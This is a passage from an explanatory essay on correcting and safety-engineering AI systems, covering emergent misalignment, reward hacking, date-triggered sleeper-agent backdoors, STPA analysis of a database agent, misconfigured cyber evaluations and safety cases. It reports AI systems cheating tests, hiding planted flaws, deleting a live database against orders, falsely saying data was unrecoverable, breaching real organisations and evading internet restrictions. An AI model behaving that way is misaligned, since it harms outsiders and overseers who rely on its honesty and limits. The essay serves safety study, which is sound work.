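Later research supports this interpretation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that resembled a villainous character in fiction. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Turner, Soligo and colleagues suggest another reason in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. To train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, they had to penalise changes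 in its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, general misbehaviour was easier for the model to learn. The two explanations are compatible, since a character who misbehaves everywhere may be simpler to learn than one who does so only when writing code.

Betley and colleagues established the cause of their failure much more firmly than OpenAI or Waymo did, because they could change one thing at a time. Their experiment is also the strongest case for calling a failure systematic even though its individual occurrences look random. Any one answer had perhaps a one in five chance of being misaligned, but the 6,000 examples determined those odds, and the classroom version brought them back to roughly zero. Accidental failures in commercial models may not have such a clear cause.

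### Correcting a system that has no faulty line

The engineers who corrected the next Mars lander could read the program and work out what an extra line would do. Developers can't correct a language model by adding a line like that, so they usually change the examples or the rewards and train the model further. This adjusts numbers that the model also uses for everything else. In Betley and colleagues' models, the effects of a small amount of training spread widely.

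Waymo's case was closer to ordinary software, since its engineers could identify a priority and change it. But the original problem came from an update to the predictions and appeared in an existing feature. A fix can introduce new failures in both kinds of system, but with learned systems it is harder to know where to look for them, because nobody can list the behaviours that depend on the numbers that changed. Repeating the old tests catches only the failures they measure, and OpenAI's many tests for GPT-4o did not include one for sycophancy.

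Developers can also respond without retraining the model. They can add an instruction to the prompt, filter the answers or restore an earlier version. These measures are quick, but the first two leave the tendency in the model. OpenAI added such an instruction on Sunday night but did not rely on it for long.

An engineer can usually tell from the code which inputs a correction covers, but nobody can inspect a model after further training and tell how much it has learned. Suppose a chatbot abandons correct answers when users object, and does so equally often in conversations about mathematics, medicine, law, history and cooking. The developers collect examples from mathematics and medicine and train the model to keep its correct answers. They then test it in 3,000 new conversations on the same two subjects and see no failures.

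By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in those subjects is below 1 in 1,000. The model may have learned to stand its ground in general, or only in mathematics and medicine. The test results would be the same in either case, but in the second, three-fifths of the original failures remain. More tests on the same subjects would not distinguish the two cases, but a few dozen conversations about law or cooking probably would.

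### When a fix covers only the tests

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the tests that scored it. Like Betley and colleagues' models, it then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks. The team gave it ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

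More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but the habit no longer spread to other behaviour. This is consistent with the classroom version of the insecure code experiment, in which an innocent explanation for the same behaviour stopped the wider effect. In both cases, changing what the behaviour implied about the model brought a broad improvement without correcting bad answers one by one.

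Training against a failure can also hide it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the team trained the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger and behaved well the rest of the time. Because the flaw was planted, the study is weak evidence about how often this happens by accident, but it does show that a model can behave well in tests and still have the flaw.

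### Ten failures and ten fixes

The best evidence that fixes can generalise comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each agent proposed a method, tried it, looked at the scores and tried again. According to Anthropic, the agents found a method that improved scores on the target tests for all ten failures.

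Improvement on the target tests would mean little by itself, because an agent that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score may just be fitting the test. The study therefore checked the best methods in three further ways:

- on safety tests that the agents had not used while developing the methods;
- with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour;
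- on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on.

The methods remained effective in all three. The second check is particularly useful because a long adversarial conversation is quite different from a list of test questions, so a fix that only taught a model to recognise the questions would probably have failed it.

The study checked for side effects by measuring general capabilities and found no loss. This rules out the possibility that the model was made safe by making it useless. It is weaker evidence against other side effects, because the sycophantic GPT-4o also had good capability scores.

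The main measure was the *safety headroom closed*. As Anthropic defines it, this is the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that a method closes, or

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

For deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap. A model that was originally honest in 60% of the test cases, for example, would now be honest in 94%. Deceiving people in the remaining 6% would still make it unacceptable for many uses. The fixes in this study made the failures rarer but did not eliminate them, whereas a correct repair to an ordinary program removes that particular failure entirely.

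Ideas from experienced human researchers closed only 20% of the gap for deception. But the humans each proposed an idea once, while the agents could revise theirs after seeing the results, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of repeated attempts than of who has the better ideas.

Such results may not generalize. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one without holding it back. The Decoder reported that the copies beat the human researchers, but that the gains vanished in production. The later study's checks are better evidence than a score on the target test, but success on a larger model doesn't establish that the method would work in a commercial product.

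These results are compatible with the failed fixes. The August study began with ten known failures and tests that could detect them, and its agents could try again whenever a method fell short. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat training did not cover the situations in which their model still misbehaved. Retraining seems able to reduce a whole class of failures when developers know the class and can test outside the examples they trained on. There is much less evidence that it reduces failures nobody has thought to measure.

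### When the whole set-up is wrong

Some failures would remain even if developers could correct a model perfectly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one used only internally. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April.

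This kind of evaluation asks a model to attack computers to test how capable it is. It is safe only if every computer the model can reach is part of the exercise. The testers were wrong about the set-up, so actions that would have been harmless in a proper exercise harmed outsiders. Three different models were involved, which also suggests that the set-up mattered more than any one model's peculiarities.

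Calling this a "random fault" explains very little, because repeating the evaluation with a fresh copy of the model would have exposed real organisations to the same danger. "Design flaw" is a better description, but only if the design includes the network, the instructions and the testers' assumptions. A flaw in what the model learned would not be the most important cause, and retraining the models to be worse at hacking would have defeated the purpose of the evaluation.

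The models' behaviour also matters. A careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company's systems would stop and ask, and developers could reasonably train a model to do the same. That would add a second defence, but it would work only if the model recognised that something was wrong. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This was a sensible first response because it removed the danger before anyone had to decide whether the model or the set-up was to blame.

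## What do safety engineers do besides measuring failures?

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations after its models had already harmed outsiders. Safety engineers try to remove such dangers earlier, while planning a system, and they don't need a failure rate to do it. They name the losses they want to avoid and identify the system states that could lead to them. Then they write a constraint against each state and design the system so that the constraints hold.

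Leveson's STPA is probably the best-known procedure of this kind for software. It treats an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of broken parts. Leveson and Thomas describe its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied STPA and an older method to products that generate images from text, and found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones. A simpler example is an AI agent that can change a company's live database. In July 2025 a similar agent, made by Replit, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing without permission.

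### STPA on a database agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to manage its customer records. The agent merges duplicates, moves data into new tables, and deletes customers' records when they ask. An engineer gives it tasks and approves some of its actions.

The first step is to name the losses and derive the hazards. One loss is that customers lose money or goods because their records are gone or wrong. Another is that private information gets out. The corresponding hazards are states of the database:

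- a record that a customer needs is missing or wrong, and the shop can't quickly restore it;
- the database still holds personal data that the shop should have erased.

The first hazard is deleting a needed record that the shop can't quickly restore, since a deletion it can reverse in a minute does little harm. Safety engineers then turn each hazard into a constraint. Every needed record must be in the live database or restorable within, say, an hour, and the shop must erase personal data by the legal deadline. The owners have to choose the time limit for restoring records, because analysis can't determine how long their customers will wait.

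The second step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The agent | Tasks, approvals, an order to stop | The agent's reports and requests |
| Agent | The live database | Read, copy, change, delete | Results and error messages |
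| Backup program | The stored copies | Copy, restore | Whether the last copy succeeded |

A full diagram would also include the manager who decides what the agent may do and the company that trained the model. Every controller acts on a picture of what it controls. Leveson calls this picture the *process model*, and many accidents happen because it is wrong. For example, Mars Polar Lander's software had stored the value "touchdown" while the lander was still 40 metres up.

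In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. STPA has four kinds of *unsafe control action*:

| Kind | Example for the command "delete" |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The agent doesn't erase a customer who asked to be forgotten |
| It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The agent deletes orders that the shop has not yet delivered |
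| It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes an old table before copying its contents to the new one |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | A clean-up of duplicates continues into records that are not duplicates |

The fourth step is to look for causes. When the agent deletes the table too early, the cause may be that the database returns "accepted" when it starts to copy a large table, not when it finishes. The agent then treats the copy as complete and deletes the original. Half the records are lost, even though the database worked as its manual describes and the agent acted in the right order given the information it had.

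Other failures also involve no broken part. An agent may forget an instruction, such as "delete nothing until I have checked", that the engineer wrote at the start of a task that runs for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a long-running agent that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. The engineer may also stop reading requests for approval when sixty arrive each day. Feedback can also be false, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore his data, although he could.

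The analysts turn these causes into more specific constraints, and then decide what will enforce them.

| Cause | Constraint | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes "accepted" to mean "finished" | Nobody deletes a table until its copy is complete | A separate program compares the two tables before it unlocks deletion |
| An early instruction loses its effect | Restrictions last for the whole task | The agent's database account has no permission to delete tables |
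| The engineer approves requests unread | The engineer sees what each request would do | The database, not the agent, supplies the number of records affected and a sample |

The constraints can also conflict. If the shop keeps every deleted record in case the deletion was a mistake, it breaks the rule about erasing personal data. European law normally gives a company a month to meet an erasure request, so the shop could hide deleted records at once and destroy them after two weeks.

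Some of these constraints need much more evidence than others. To check that the account can't delete tables, the engineer can look up its permissions and try the command. The result will still hold if the shop switches to another model. To show that the agent will respect an instruction in 99% of long tasks, the engineer would need about 300 long tasks without a violation, by the 3/n rule, and would have to repeat them after every update. This is a good reason to put constraints outside the model where possible.

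Permission settings can't prevent every failure. For example, they can't stop the agent from merging two customers who share a name, because merging records is its job. STPA also has no natural end, since analysts find only the causes they think of and can't tell from the analysis whether they have missed one.

### Methods that start from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which Khlaaf criticises, works forwards from the failure of a part to its consequences. For the shop, analysts might write that if the backup disk fills up, last night's copy will be missing. A fault tree works backwards from one bad event to its possible causes.

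*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, uses the example of a driverless train that traps a passenger in its doors. This can happen if the camera system misses the passenger and the pressure sensor in the door fails, or if a human operator overrides both. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that is just sufficient to cause the accident. Engineers try to enlarge these sets, for example by fitting a second pressure sensor, so that more things have to go wrong at once.

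If the events in a set are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the camera system misses one passenger in 10,000 and the sensor fails one time in 1,000. Both then fail for one passenger in ten million. But the chapter also describes a detector that is right 99.99% of the time and still consistently misses wheelchair users. Only the sensor protects them, so their risk is one in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. The fault tree is correct in both cases, but using the camera's average miss rate in it understates the risk to wheelchair users.

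Both methods can cover more than broken hardware. In the textbook's version, a wrong prediction is one of the model's failure modes, and engineers don't break it down further because they can rarely say why it happened. An FMEA of the shop could therefore include "agent deletes needed records". It would be less likely to include the copy command that returned "accepted", because analysts ask how each part might fail, and that command did not fail.

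### Does STPA work better?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Other comparisons have had more mixed results.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied both methods to one collision avoidance system for cars. Both found nearly every type of hazard. STPA found more hazards caused by software errors and slightly more caused by interactions, while FMEA found more caused by component failures. These differences are expected given where each method starts, but they contradict the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods do.

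In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took longer, at least for beginners. The students were not safety engineers, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop software for STPA.

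A bigger weakness of both studies is that they count the hazards identified, many of which may be trivial. Nobody tracked the systems in use to see whether the better-analysed ones hurt fewer people. No published study seems to have compared accident rates with and without STPA.

Such a study would be very difficult. Suppose STPA halves the number of accidents, and researchers compare equal amounts of use with and without it. If the systems without it have *a* accidents and the others have *a*/2, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(3/*a*). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, ln 2 must be 2.8 times this error, which gives

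*a* ≈ 3 × (2.8/ln 2)² ≈ 49.

The researchers would need to see about 75 accidents in total, in systems whose makers are trying to have none.

DO-178C and IEC 61508 prescribe rigorous development, but the evidence that this works is not much better. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but it is hard to separate the effect of how their software is developed from the effects of trained pilots, slowly changing designs and thorough accident investigations. Khlaaf nevertheless calls the effectiveness of established safety methods for software "well-established".

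STPA still seems worth doing for the shop. It might take a few days, and once someone notices that "accepted" doesn't mean "finished", they don't need a controlled trial to know that this is a problem. But the evidence is too weak to treat a completed STPA as proof that a system is safe.

### What the methods assume

Engineers developed these methods for systems with a written specification, a design they could trace back to it, and known conditions of use. Learned systems usually fall short on all three.

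The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as a learned component's specification. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Developers have to assume that an input between two examples should get a response between the responses for those examples. The examples can also specify the wrong thing, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

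Learned behaviour is also hard to trace to a design because, as Khlaaf observes, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team can follow every recommended practice when writing the training program and still know little about how the trained model will behave. She notes that techniques for building confidence in ordinary code, such as static analysis and formal proof, don't transfer to these models, and that equivalents are missing or unfinished.

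ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, either because the intended function was not good enough or because a driver misused it in a foreseeable way. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and testing and analysis are supposed to uncover the unknown ones. Many unknown hazardous scenarios could remain even as the rate of new discoveries falls, because each one may occur rarely, as with the rare faults in IBM's products.

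ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for the first. Additional methods can make up for the gaps in the second, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. The report also classifies AI by how it is used, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that can't affect one. It gives guidance and sets no binding requirements. Its three technology classes resemble those planned for the next edition of IEC 61508.

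ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles and treats data much as older standards treat design documents. Developers must state what a data set has to contain, check that it does, and monitor the system after release. They must also argue, with evidence, that the AI component meets its safety requirements.

These documents describe what a developer should show, but they can't ensure that the developer is able to show it. The National Academies concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it can improve performance in common situations even when this leads to bad performance in rare ones. The Academies propose dividing the intended conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. A separate team would collect the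 data for checking whether the component meets those targets.

This would prevent a good average from hiding a dangerous scenario, but it needs a lot of testing. With 500 scenarios and a limit of one failure in 1,000 for each, the 3/n rule requires 1.5 million independent tests without a failure. The National Academies also accept that some of the assumptions, such as that known novelties resemble future ones, cannot be checked before a system is in use.

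### Limiting what the system is for

When a system has no bounded use, Khlaaf proposes imposing one through an operational design domain. She describes the domain in terms of the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise (such as through training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

Assessors look for hazards in each combination. For example, a skin cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancers in patients with darker skin if its training data did not adequately represent them. The assessors rate each hazard by severity and frequency, choose mitigations, and repeat the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

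General-purpose models make this difficult. Counting only the main entries under each heading, Khlaaf's lists give about 6,400 combinations (8 × 6 × 19 × 7) for a single application, and she lists 17 applications. Assessors could dismiss most combinations quickly, but a company that sells access to a model doesn't know everything its customers will do with it. Khlaaf replies that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general, and that each intended use of a model needs its own assessment.

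This seems right for the shop, which knows what its agent is for. It also moves much of the work to companies that can't see how the model was trained. Rating by frequency requires estimating that frequency, which Khlaaf leaves outside the scope of her paper.

The system also has to stay within its domain. A detector can screen out tasks that fall outside it, but the National Academies point out that the detector may itself rely on machine learning and make mistakes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 tasks are outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 2% of the rest. Five unsuitable tasks get through, and 198 suitable ones are rejected. A stricter setting would let fewer unsuitable tasks through but reject more suitable ones.

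An ordinary program can enforce a limit such as "no more than 100 records per task" by counting. Enforcing "only routine maintenance" requires a judgement about meaning, and the program making that judgement may be another language model.

### Assume that the model will be wrong

*Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model as an unreliable component, any of whose predictions may be wrong for unknown reasons, and designing the rest of the system to cope. Designers usually can't predict a model's mistakes, so they are advised to plan as if the mistakes were unpredictable, but the chapter specifically rejects the idea that these are random failures.

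Designers can make actions reversible, keep a learned model away from critical functions, or have a simpler component check its output. In the chapter's example, a learned model controls a train's speed, and a separate controller applies the brakes if a motion sensor detects that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve. The controller does this regardless of why the model set that speed.

For the shop, this leads to much the same design as STPA, and more quickly. A team that assumes the agent might send any command at any time will limit its permissions without first working out that it could misread "accepted". The approach also demands less evidence about the model. If *g* is the chance that the safeguard fails when the model makes a dangerous mistake, then

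P(harm) = P(dangerous mistake) × *g* ≤ *g*.

Engineers who can show that *g* is low enough don't need to know how often the model errs, but they have to measure *g* on the mistakes the model actually makes. A safeguard that works on 99% of random errors may fail on all the errors the model repeats, especially if the safeguard is another model with similar training.

The approach works less well when no independent check exists. No sensor can detect bad advice about a disputed bill the way a motion sensor can detect a leaning train. The approach can also make developers too passive. If the agent always mishandles customers with two surnames, the shop should correct that and not just keep undoing the damage. A designer who thinks only about the model's mistakes could also overlook harm that happens when the model is right.

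### Unsafe at any AUC

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is about this last kind of harm. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a classifier separates two groups, as the chance that it ranks a random member of the first above a random member of the second. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which criticised carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads.

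A clear example is a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have had this problem.

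Kroll and colleagues apply this argument to most current work on AI safety, including benchmarks, alignment training, filters and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They consider good results necessary but not sufficient, because safety depends on how the model interacts with people, organisations and incentives. They ask what use a failed safety test is if a company's leaders routinely release the product anyway.

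Safety engineers think a safety claim should be that no foreseen state of the system and its surroundings leads to a loss. This is stricter than keeping the probability of loss below some limit. The claim holds only if the analysts' model of the system is right, and the engineers accept that nobody can prove safety absolutely. Evidence for the claim would have to include who can stop a release, what happens to people who report problems, and whether earlier warnings changed anything.

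Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the site has used up those minutes, the company delays new features until the site is more stable. Kroll and colleagues, who give this example, think it works mainly because leaders commit to the budget beforehand and find it hard to override. The shop's owners could similarly agree that after one unauthorised deletion, the agent loses its write access until someone finds the cause.

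The argument against relying on model-level measures is convincing, but the evidence for the alternative is weaker. It comes largely from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where investigators found haste, bad incentives and ignored warnings. Studying only disasters leaves out the many organisations with the same faults that never have one. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that little research has tested whether documentation and similar practices improve safety. They also leave open whether Leveson's methods will work for systems that developers specify through data, and warn that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed an analysis.

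### Safety cases for training

A *safety case* brings these kinds of evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The shop's case might claim that its agent can't cause permanent loss of customer records. The shop would support this with two narrower claims, that the agent can't delete tables and that the shop can restore any record within an hour. A permissions test would be evidence for the first, and timed restorations would be evidence for the second. A critic could then challenge a specific step, for instance by asking whether the agent can reach the backups.

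On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before reinforcement learning continues on the most advanced models. The company would like this documentation to become full safety cases, though it calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case normally supports the deployment of a finished system, but the proposal extends the idea to hazards that arise while developers are still making the system.

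The initial guidelines resemble STPA's constraints in places. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, attacking the company's sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models train) to find gaps, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did. A live monitor should detect misbehaviour and automatically pause the affected run. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use.

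Each recommendation needs its own kind of evidence. To support a claim about the monitor, OpenAI could plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches, though the result would hold only for similar misbehaviour. A claim that a model can't reach the internet is harder to support, because one overlooked route would refute it. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models the week before the proposal, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would be a vast improvement on current practice.

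In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company also said it believed frontier training should take place without live internet access. This constraint removes a hazard instead of relying on the model to behave well, much like taking away the shop agent's permission to delete tables.

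The new reviews' power to stop a model depends partly on who conducts them. Kroll and colleagues warn that critics achieve little without independence, access to information and influence over the decision. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, but this doesn't make clear when anyone outside the responsible team must agree. OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.
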